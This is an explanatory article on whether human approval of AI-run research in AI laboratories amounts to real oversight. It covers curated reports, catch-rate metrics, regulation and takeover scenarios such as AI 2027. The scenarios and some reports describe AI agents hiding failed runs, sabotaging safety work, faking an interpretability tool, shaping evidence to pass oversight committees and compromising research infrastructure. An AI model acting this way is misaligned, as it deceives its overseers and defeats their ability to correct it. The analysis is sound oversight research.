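# Human approval of AI research when the AI decides what the humans see

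## How AI systems do research and what people approve

Human approval of AI research means that AI systems do the research, but a person must consent before it goes ahead or before others rely on its results. This matters most inside the companies that build large AI models, where AI systems write much of the new code, run experiments and draft the write-ups, often to build the next AI system. People keep the formal power to decide, but an AI usually writes the report they read and chooses what goes in it.

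A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up research tasks with little human help. It is normally built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to tools that let it write code, run it, read the output and try again. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as a research agent if it chooses the next step itself within at least one stage of the research. A chatbot that answers one prompt at a time does not qualify, because a person drives every step. The approver is the person whose consent the work needs.

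The research group Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the study, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the findings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) sorts the output of the company's own agents into these categories. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. So people mostly still decide what to work on, while agents do more and more of the other phases, including communicating the findings, which produces what the approver reads.

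### A week of experiments in two pages

In a hypothetical project, a researcher at an AI laboratory wants the next model to be better at mathematics and suspects that its training text contains too much low-quality material. The researcher asks research agents to find a filter for the text that raises the maths score of a small test model without making the model more willing to help with dangerous requests. The agents look up earlier work, propose filters, write the code, train a small model on each version of the text and test it, and they use each day's scores to decide what to try next. After a week, they have run 40 experiments. Another AI system goes through the logs and writes a two-page report with one chart. According to the report, the best filter raised the maths score by three points, three repeat runs showed the same gain, and the model passed a refusal test, a set of dangerous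 requests that it should turn down. The system recommends using the filter in a training run a hundred times larger. The researcher reads the two pages and approves the larger run.

Real projects already look much like this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one of its own from April 2026 in *When AI builds itself*. Agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale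 models, and the approver in the invented project would want to know that before paying for a run a hundred times larger.

### Where the approver comes in

A laboratory could ask for a person's consent at five points in the invented project.

| Point | What the person consents to | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The goal and the first batch of filters | An agent's one-page proposal |
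| Compute | Processor time for the small runs, later for the large one | A cost estimate and the expected gain |
| Code | Changes to the laboratory's training software | The changed lines, an agent's description of them, test results |
| Result | The finding that the filter works and does no harm | The two-page report |
| Release | Use of the finished model by staff or the public | A digest of many such reports, with a recommendation |

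Everything in the right-hand column is a readout. A readout is whatever the approver sees about the work, such as a summary, chart, dashboard or recommendation. It is a curated readout if an AI chose or worded its contents, whether that is the AI whose work is being judged or another one. Most entries in the column are curated readouts.

Code is a partial exception, because the changed lines are the work itself and a competent approver can read them. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three quarters of Google's new code and human developers review it. But AI now does some of the reviewing too. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and an automated Claude reviewer looks for defects in proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic later calculated that reviewing every change this way would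 have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, but these were mistakes that the company's engineers had missed, so the figure doesn't show how many of Claude's own mistakes a second Claude would find.

As AI systems do more of the work themselves, the approver sees less of it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) retells a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer could have refused. But the diagnosis, the repair and the evidence that the repair worked all came from Claude, so an engineer who wanted a second opinion would have had to seek it elsewhere.

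To decide whether to release a new model, the approver needs an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of research into a judgement of how likely the model is to be safe. The approver is then two steps away from any details omitted from the separate reports, because the assessment is based on the reports and the reports are based on the research.

### What a readout leaves out

Suppose that in the complete record of the 40 experiments, seven runs crashed or the agents stopped them early. Another twenty-one tested filters that brought no gain. The remaining twelve tested filters from one family, and all of them raised the maths score, but in four the model became more willing to help with dangerous requests. On Wednesday, the agents also replaced the refusal test with a shorter one because the original took three hours per model. The two pages include none of this, although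 every sentence in them is true.

The failed runs matter because a success among many attempts could be due to chance. If no filter had any effect, and each experiment had a one-in-twenty probability of showing a gain by luck, the probability of at least one apparent success in 40 independent experiments would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A reader who sees only the success cannot tell whether it was luck. The three repeat runs offer some protection, provided that the agents did not run nine and report three. The four abandoned filters also suggest that this whole family of filters may remove text from which the model learns to refuse, an effect that could return in the larger run. The shorter test may be worse at detecting the problem.

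A two-page account of 40 experiments has to omit nearly everything, and human scientists also leave out failed runs, so a doubtful reader needs a way to check the account against the underlying records. Ding and colleagues examined the public record of 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds (which fix the chance elements of an experiment) or execution traces (step-by-step logs of what the system did) needed to reproduce a run. Code shows how an experiment could have run, but not how many times it ran or which outcome the system kept. The survey lists picking results afterwards from many attempts as one way a machine-written paper can mislead. A company presumably keeps such logs for its internal agents, but they help the approver only if someone reads them.

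*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a dashboard that helps humans oversee many automated research projects at once. Pal and Mueller tried it on the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), a group of agents that take a study from idea to manuscript. FARS started on February 12, 2026 and ran for more than 417 hours, producing over 166 papers, about one every two and a half hours. The dashboard covers the first 103. It shows each paper as a dot on a map, close to papers with similar content. The dot's colour shows the paper's review score, and its size shows how much the paper differs from the rest. Other views chart which weaknesses recur, which ones occur together and how they change over time. Low-scoring papers more often had weak baseline comparisons, missing related work and too little statistical checking, a pattern that would be hard to notice from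 reading a handful of papers.

All of this is based on the papers, their reviews and scores, and metadata. The scores come from PaperReview.ai, an automated reviewer. An OpenAI model extracted the weaknesses from its reviews, and people then checked and standardised the categories. Users of the map therefore see an AI's opinion of AI-written papers about AI-run experiments. Studies that FARS dropped before writing them up do not appear on the map. Pal and Mueller write that AIMC does not validate scientific claims and that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors of the systems they review. AIMC is meant to direct scarce attention. About three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, in the "acceptable" band, and Pal and Mueller suggest putting more effort into borderline papers than into the collection as a whole. But a fluent paper with a hidden flaw would score comfortably and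 so get less checking than a clumsy, honest one.

### How far the automation has gone

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and the mix of those tasks changed during the year. The rise may reflect better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. Performance is also very uneven across tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 75% failure rate on complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

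Google DeepMind was more cautious in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the laboratory's AI research. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, since agents can finish more of the tasks that people give them while slower steps limit the pace of the research as a whole. The laboratory's tone has since shifted. In an interview on November 29, covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

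Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a different measure, an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude studied how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude rated the degree of automation. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge its agents' success in its September figures, so what both companies know about their own automation is already informed by curated readouts.

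Outsiders can check only some of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so everyone else has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

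None of these measurements suggests that AI systems have stopped making errors that approvers could find. OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about their agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six leading models attempted the group's own office tasks and none met its standard for employees.

As agents come to work unaided, researchers lose their first-hand view of the work and are left with the readout. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who has to step in halfway sees the crashed run or the awkward workaround directly, even if nobody planned this as oversight. By October, agents at OpenAI were putting in 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, a volume that makes it even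 harder for researchers to look beyond the readout.

People who approve AI research can turn it down. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service on which it trained models and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The researcher in the invented project could also have turned down the larger run. But the good reasons to do so, the four filters that weakened refusals and the change of test, were in the logs and not in the two pages. Because the grounds for saying no come from the system being judged, a veto alone does not settle whether approval counts as oversight, or how much it protects against that system's mistakes or deceptions.

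## When an approval counts as oversight

Suppose that in the week before the invented project's two-page report, no abandoned filter had weakened refusals and the agents had kept the original test. The report could have contained the same sentences and the same chart, and the researcher would still have approved the larger run. Nobody could therefore tell from the approval whether the project had those flaws.

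An approval counts as oversight only if the approver would have decided differently had the work been flawed, and if a refusal would have changed what happened next. Nobody can observe the first condition in a single case, because the work is either flawed or sound. Over many decisions, it shows up as a lower approval rate for flawed work than for sound work.

### Pass rate, catch rate and discrimination

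The pass rate is the share of sound work that an approver approves. The catch rate is the share of flawed work that the approver rejects or sends back. Discrimination is the pass rate plus the catch rate minus one, or equivalently, the approval rate for sound work minus the approval rate for flawed work. It is zero if approval does not depend on whether the work is sound, and one if the approver never makes a mistake. Medical statisticians use the same quantity, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests.

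Suppose research agents submit 100 proposals, 20 of them flawed. A lenient approver passes 95% of the sound proposals and 90% of the flawed ones, so 18 of the 94 approved proposals (19%) are flawed. If every proposal had been approved unread, 20% would have been flawed. A careful approver also passes 95% of the sound proposals but catches 80% of the flawed ones, so 4 of the 80 approved proposals (5%) are flawed. Discrimination, the pass rate for sound proposals minus the pass rate for flawed ones, is 0.05 for the lenient approver and 0.75 for the careful one.

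Rejecting more proposals does not by itself improve the work that gets approved. An approver who tossed a coin would stop 10 of the 20 flawed proposals and 40 of the 80 sound ones, and 20% of the approved work would still be flawed. The approval rate is a poor guide too, since the careful approver would also approve 94% of proposals if only one in 75 were flawed. An outsider who knows only that rate cannot tell whether the approver is negligent or the agents rarely submit flawed proposals.

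Detection rates also vary by type of flaw. An approver might catch almost all code that fails to run but none of the studies with unreported failures, and an average of the two rates would hide that the second is zero.

The readout limits how well an approver can tell flawed projects from sound ones. Suppose that every sound project produces a clean report, that 70% of flawed projects do too, and that the approver has nothing else to go on. Refusing every report with a visible problem gives a catch rate of 30% and a discrimination of 0.3. More skilful reading cannot raise the discrimination further. Refusing some clean reports as well would lower the pass rate by more than it raised the catch rate.

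### Better than deciding without the readout

Even an approver with positive discrimination may not be worth having. A second measure compares decisions made with the readout against the best decision available without it. Suppose each approved proposal brings a benefit of 1 if it is sound and causes a loss if it is flawed, while a refusal brings nothing. Without the readout, the choice in the example is between approving all 100 proposals and refusing them all.

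| Loss from each flawed proposal | Approve all | Refuse all | Lenient approver | Careful approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 58 | 72 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 60 |
| 10 | −120 | 0 | −104 | 36 |
| 20 | −320 | 0 | −284 | −4 |

At a loss of 1, the lenient approver does slightly worse than no review, because four sound proposals are blocked to stop two flawed ones. At a loss of 10, refusing every proposal would be better. The lenient approver beats both blanket rules only when the loss is between 2 and about 4.2. The careful approver beats them when the loss is between 0.25 and 19, but above that, refusing everything is again better. If releasing a dangerous model would do a hundred times more harm than releasing a safe one would do good, a catch rate of 80% is too low to justify release on the approver's judgment, at least when a fifth of the candidates are dangerous.

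In a real laboratory, the approver might know the agents' track record or be able to rerun one experiment, so the readout would have to improve on a decision that was already better informed. The readout can also do harm if it leads someone to approve what they would otherwise have refused.

A refusal has to make a difference, as OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to shut down its training service plainly did. But a refusal achieves less if the agents can reword the proposal and submit it again. If the careful approver judges each submission afresh, the chance of catching the same flawed proposal three times in a row is 0.8³, or 51%, so nearly half of the flawed proposals would get through by the third attempt. An approver who remembered the earlier refusals would presumably do better.

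### Authority, control and understanding

Economists have long distinguished the right to decide from control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls these formal authority and real authority. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn how good several projects are, and at least one project is so bad that neither would choose at random. If the boss learns the facts, the boss picks the project. Otherwise the boss accepts the subordinate's suggestion, provided that their interests overlap enough, because the alternative is to do nothing. If the boss learns the facts 10% of the time and the subordinate 90%, the boss decides in 10% of cases and the subordinate in effect decides in 81%, even though the boss could overrule the subordinate every time. In the other 9%, neither knows enough to act.

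Accepting the subordinate's suggestion is rational in this model, so an approval can be sensible and still fail the test. Such an approval reflects the boss's trust in the subordinate and nothing about the particular project. Something similar may be happening in AI laboratories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers increasingly depend on AI models "even to perceive the world". But the boss in the theoretical model learns either everything or nothing, whereas the reader of a curated readout learns only the part that the subordinate has chosen.

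Philosophers took up this question while studying autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it. This is close to asking whether an approval would change if the work were flawed. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

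The test proposed here has no requirement like tracing. A person who repeated the verdicts of an excellent checking program would have a high catch rate without understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". They propose that independent auditors ask the responsible researchers to explain their work without help from an AI, and that the work stop if they can't. "Meaningless" seems too strong for a person who relays reliable warnings, because flawed work does get stopped. But all of the protection comes from the program, and the person could not tell if it began to fail.

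*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises how Sterz and colleagues break effective oversight down further, into four requirements. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, self-control (which fatigue undermines) and the motivation to do the job properly. Without the means to intervene, a refusal has no effect, and a lack of any of the other three can explain a low catch rate. Faas and colleagues also ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. The participants knew the subject and had sample solutions, but they had only 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

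### The right number from the wrong fly

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), from the research institute Data & Society, is the closest study of these conditions in scientific work. It names four components of effective oversight: knowing what a system can and cannot do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, but builders of the systems they observed mostly provided for intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

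They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing AI agents on routine tasks. In one task, an agent had to use video data to calculate each fruit fly's average speed with a small light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its output file was tidy and its numbers fell within the permitted margin, so the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they checked its steps, they found that it had used data from one fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed, for the whole group.

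No reader of the output could have caught the shortcut, because an agent that followed the right method could have produced an equally acceptable file. With another batch of flies, the same shortcut might have given a badly wrong answer.

Giving humans the complete record does little to solve the problem. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, worked on a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words.

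Ryo, the project's lead researcher, had a quicker check for a different task, in which agents labeled when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, there is an error earlier in the analysis. This works because Ryo knows how flies walk and does not have to rely on the agent's account. However, he described an error that the check can miss. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame and still produce a plausible plot.

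These are a few cases from one laboratory, and the scientists were testing agents, not deciding whether to approve the agents' work. The cases show how a competent reader can miss a flaw completely, but not how often this happens.

### What the rules require

In March 2024, scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. The IDAIS website lists the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio among the signatories of the resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement requires "explicit human approval and assistance" before an AI can copy or improve itself, which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Another of its red lines rules out systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about how likely or able they are to cross the other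 lines.

Together, the two lines come close to requiring informed approval. But the statement does not define approval, and a readout that merely exaggerates a filter's benefits would not cross the line on deception. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Cundy and Duan, 2025), a follow-up published a year later, concedes that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". It recommends that developers themselves understand the safety-critical details of automated AI development. By that standard, the researcher with the two pages should have known about the change of test.

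The most detailed legal model is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, dated July 27, 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must reach its user in a form that enables the overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
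- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The last two items make a refusal effective. The others should help an approver notice flaws, but the article sets no minimum share of flaws to catch and doesn't require anyone to measure how many are caught. Bodkin and colleagues observe that it also doesn't specify how much the overseers must understand. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that such rules assume reviewers can scrutinise everything they approve, however much there is.

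Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its start to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The start was delayed mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Even then, it will probably not apply to most approvals of AI research, because AI research is not among the listed uses. The European Union also exempts systems that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research on AI systems before they go on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the first exemption still in place after the July amendments. It is debatable whether an agent that helps build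 a company's next commercial model is used solely for research. For now, though, a laboratory that has people approve its agents' work does so mostly by choice and to its own standard.

### Protection, blame and the power to stop

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if the oversight does not work. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having a person sign off. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green found that most of the evidence shows people performing the required oversight badly. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges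 did depart from the advice of risk-assessment algorithms, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release, and Green considers these departures mostly harmful. A person who often overrules a machine therefore does not necessarily catch a large share of its errors.

Green's second criticism is that such policies legitimise faulty systems. They create a false sense of security, and agencies and vendors can blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. In the example of the 100 proposals, this could make matters worse. Suppose the laboratory already has an automatic check that stops half of the flawed proposals and none of the sound ones, so that 90 get through, of which 11% are flawed. If the laboratory drops the check because a person must now approve each proposal, and that person is the lenient approver, the flawed share of approved proposals rises to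 19%.

It is unclear how well Green's evidence applies to AI research, because it predates today's research agents and mostly concerns officials who use predictions about individuals. A researcher may be better at judging an experiment than a police officer is at judging a facial match. But a judge can read the case file and hear the defendant, while someone approving a two-page report may have no other source of information.

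People may also blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several high-profile accidents with automated systems and the media coverage that followed. The phrase describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains in its account of Elish's work that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. If the larger training run in the invented project produced a dangerous model, the record would show that the researcher had approved it. People could easily conclude that the researcher had been careless, although a careful reader of those two pages would have approved it too.

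A defender of human approval can reply that, even when reviewers catch few flaws, approval makes someone accountable, deters poor work and preserves people's power to stop the research.

Accountability can raise the catch rate. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But extra checking helps only if the problem is visible in what the reviewer sees. The researcher could have spent all day on the two pages without finding the abandoned filters. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise it needs.

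Deterrence reduces the number of flawed proposals that reach the approver. If the prospect of review cut them from 20 to 10 in 100, fewer than 10% of the lenient approver's approvals would be flawed, a bigger improvement than that approver's own judgement brings. It is less clear who would be deterred. A reviewer known to miss nine flaws in ten would not deter anyone much. A scientist may still fear for their reputation, but an agent's response to likely refusal depends on its training, and it might make its reports more persuasive instead of improving its work.

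The power to stop has the strongest claim to being valuable on its own, because it remains useful when a problem comes to light in some other way. Somebody must still find the problem while stopping can help, such as during a training run, because a laboratory cannot take back a model that the public has already downloaded.

A weak approver may therefore be worth keeping, so long as nobody relaxes another safeguard because of the approval. Green does not want to abolish human oversight either, but proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the planned oversight works and then submit the evidence to public review. A laboratory that cites human approval as a reason to trust its AI-run research could reasonably face the same requirement.

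## Scenarios in which human approval becomes empty

Much of the concern about human approval of AI research comes from scenarios, which are fictional accounts of AI development, told step by step over several years. In the best-known ones, people keep their formal authority long after it has stopped affecting what happens. The scenarios share a sequence of events, and researchers can compare each event with evidence.

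### The same evidence and two votes

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month account of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own AI research. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, OpenBrain's model Agent-3 arrives in March 2027.

The company's researchers gradually lose the ability to follow the AIs' work. By April, they need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. An older model, Agent-2, helps supervise it, which keeps the workload manageable but leaves a weaker system judging a stronger one. Agent-3 sometimes covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. This becomes rarer with training, either because Agent-3 has become more honest or because it has become better at lying. By June, the researchers wake each morning to another week's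 worth of progress. When they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times faster than people, and the staff "can barely follow along". They now oversee the AIs roughly as a board of directors oversees a company.

OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence against Agent-4. Copies of the model get better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to them, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Probes, which pick up rough signs of what a model is thinking about, detect thoughts of deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. But probes also raise false alarms, and none of this is proof. After the team's memo leaks to the press, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers ask the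 committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the leading Chinese company is only two months behind.

The story then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The members have heard the same evidence in both, but two of them weigh it differently against the fear of losing the race. Much of that evidence came from people who distrusted Agent-4, so the committee's approval is still meaningful up to this point.

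In AI Futures Project's race ending, after the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. When people ask about its research, Agent-4 pretends that the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure that none appears. It also supplies reasons for trust, including a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives correct answers in every test, then wrongly reports that the real model is harmless.

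People can still read all the code but no longer understand it. Agent-5 doesn't fake the code because it judges the risk of discovery too great. By mid-2028, Agent-5 needs permission for high-level decisions and almost always gets it. In 2030, the AI that has replaced it kills nearly everyone. In the ending, human-like creatures bred to satisfy one of Agent-4's leftover drives sit in offices "viewing readouts" and excitedly approve of everything.

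In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate. The copies now have to write to each other in English, and weaker models read all of it. Several dozen outside researchers join the investigation. They isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. Every copy claims the work is too complicated to explain. Under further questioning, the copies contradict one another because none knows what the others have said. The investigators learn that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries that people could have understood and used. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds a model whose reasoning people can read, but which speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

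Scott Alexander, who rewrote the AI 2027 scenario to make it more engaging, calls AI communication "pivotal" in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In the disastrous branch, the models think and communicate in strings of numbers that nobody can read. In the other branch, the company accepts weaker models so that people can read what they think and communicate.

An AI that can manage the committee in November might be expected to prevent an unfavourable vote in October. The writers' partial explanation is that Agent-4 may be much better at research than at office politics, and that the committee may have acted out of its sight. If neither is true, the slowdown ending is the less believable one. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on a few months' delay being enough to solve the problem,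 and had trouble finding one that seemed realistic. A later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind and drops the assumption that the company can simply shut Agent-4 down.

### Good numbers in a world that few people understand

The safety researcher Paul Christiano has written two stories with no committee and no decisive vote. In the first, from 2019, an AI can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but it can't learn in the same way how to help Bob work out whether he should. As AI improves, the world gets much better at reaching measurable goals, and people have to rely on measurable substitutes for what they want. At first, they notice when a substitute fails and improve it, but eventually this also becomes too complex for them, and AI systems take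 it over. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really are getting richer for a while.

The second half of that story is about systems that seek influence for its own sake. If people give more power to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way for such a system to gain power. Better tests may then just select the systems that are best at passing them.

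The second story, Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), describes how the measurements become unreliable. AI systems run factories, investments and defence. People can no longer judge the designs, so they judge the results. In early scandals, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter without any revenue behind it. In another, drones in a war game let the enemy take a city after arranging for the messages from the city to look fine.

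In one scenario, people respond sensibly to each scandal. They penalise the AI whenever a good report later turns out to be false, they audit the auditors, and they install so many cameras that a hundred others would see any tampering with one. The systems learn to avoid whatever someone might later recognise as a problem, and this works for a long time. But machines increasingly build the sensors, maintain the records and run the investigations, and they aim to ensure that nobody ever reports trouble. Human chief executives can still talk as if they understood their companies, because AI assistants write their talking points. Eventually, machines take over the sensors and make them show that all is well, and people are dead or powerless before any report mentions a problem.

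In this story, two kinds of AI auditor investigate claims of danger. One always finds no problem, so its catch rate is zero. The other, trained to be sceptical, always finds a problem that it cannot explain in terms people understand, so its pass rate is zero. Neither answer depends on the facts, so both auditors have a discrimination of zero, and asking both adds nothing.

Christiano does not present this story as a forecast. Compared with what he expects, making AI systems pursue what people want is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. In discussions of the earlier story, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He does seem to take a general loss of understanding seriously. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*,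 he describes the most likely danger as a world in which very few people understand the most important domains.

### Outmatched or blindfolded

A June 2026 research agenda called human-guided agentic research opens with a much smaller scenario, which requires neither a takeover nor a superhuman AI. A safety researcher a year or two in the future starts a project and has to decide what to type. A swarm of agents works for a week, and then the lead agent reports the results. The researcher has to judge whether the agents cheated, sabotaged the work or did it badly. The researcher also needs to know which lines of enquiry the agents followed, which they left alone, and whether those choices were deliberate.

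The agenda contrasts the swarm story with scalable oversight, the study of how weaker overseers, including weaker AIs, can supervise stronger systems. It describes humans as "outmatched" in scalable oversight and "blindfolded" in the swarm story. An outmatched overseer could study the full record and still miss the flaw, while a blindfolded overseer would see it if shown the relevant part.

The two-page report on training filters doesn't tell the researcher that four filters weakened the model's refusals, a finding whose importance any competent person would understand at once. The OpenBrain staff in late 2027 can see the code but cannot follow it. Better records and displays could help people in the researcher's position. People in the staff's position would need explanations from another AI, and some reason to trust them.

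The distinction is less clear for open-ended research. According to the agenda, when agents explore many branches, one unnoticed error can invalidate all the work built on it, and tracing the error back through several layers is difficult. A person might understand every step and still not have time to review them all.

### The argument in five premises

With the drones and the committee removed, the stories share one argument:

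1. AI systems do most of the research.
2. People see the research through reports that AI systems make.
3. The reports favour approval.
4. People cannot check behind the reports, or do not.
5. Errors surface too late to correct.

If all five are true, people go on approving research and their approval gives no protection.

Approval becomes empty only when reports on flawed work look the same as reports on sound work. Reports that merely favour approval are not enough. If every report were equally positive in tone but flawed projects still produced slightly less impressive reports, an experienced approver could learn to discount the tone and spot the difference. Even when the reports look the same, people who checked the records could still catch the flaws, and the laboratory could still stop the work if errors surfaced early.

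Each premise is a claim about laboratories that observation could support or undermine.

| Premise | An observation that would support it | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research | A project goes on much as before when its researchers leave for a month | The project slows sharply or goes astray without them |
| People see it through AI-made reports | Access records show that approvers seldom open the logs | Approvers often rerun an experiment or read the logs before they decide |
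| The reports favour approval | Reports on projects with known flaws read like reports on sound ones | Reports usually disclose the flaws that a later audit finds |
| People cannot or do not check | Reviewers with complete records and plenty of time miss most errors planted to test them | Reviewers find most of the planted errors and use the records in ordinary work too |
| Errors surface too late | Laboratories find serious errors only after release, or after much other work has come to depend on them | Laboratories find most serious errors while they can still undo them |

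The first premise is only partly true today. People already depend heavily on AI-made reports, but they still mostly decide what to work on. Even in June 2027, OpenBrain would fail the test in the table, because removing its human researchers would halve the speed of its research.

Evidence on the next two premises is more mixed. The way developers train models gives reason to expect reports slanted towards winning approval, and experiments with experts bear on how often people check. The biologists who caught the one-fly shortcut were able to check, but they were testing the agent and had a reason to look.

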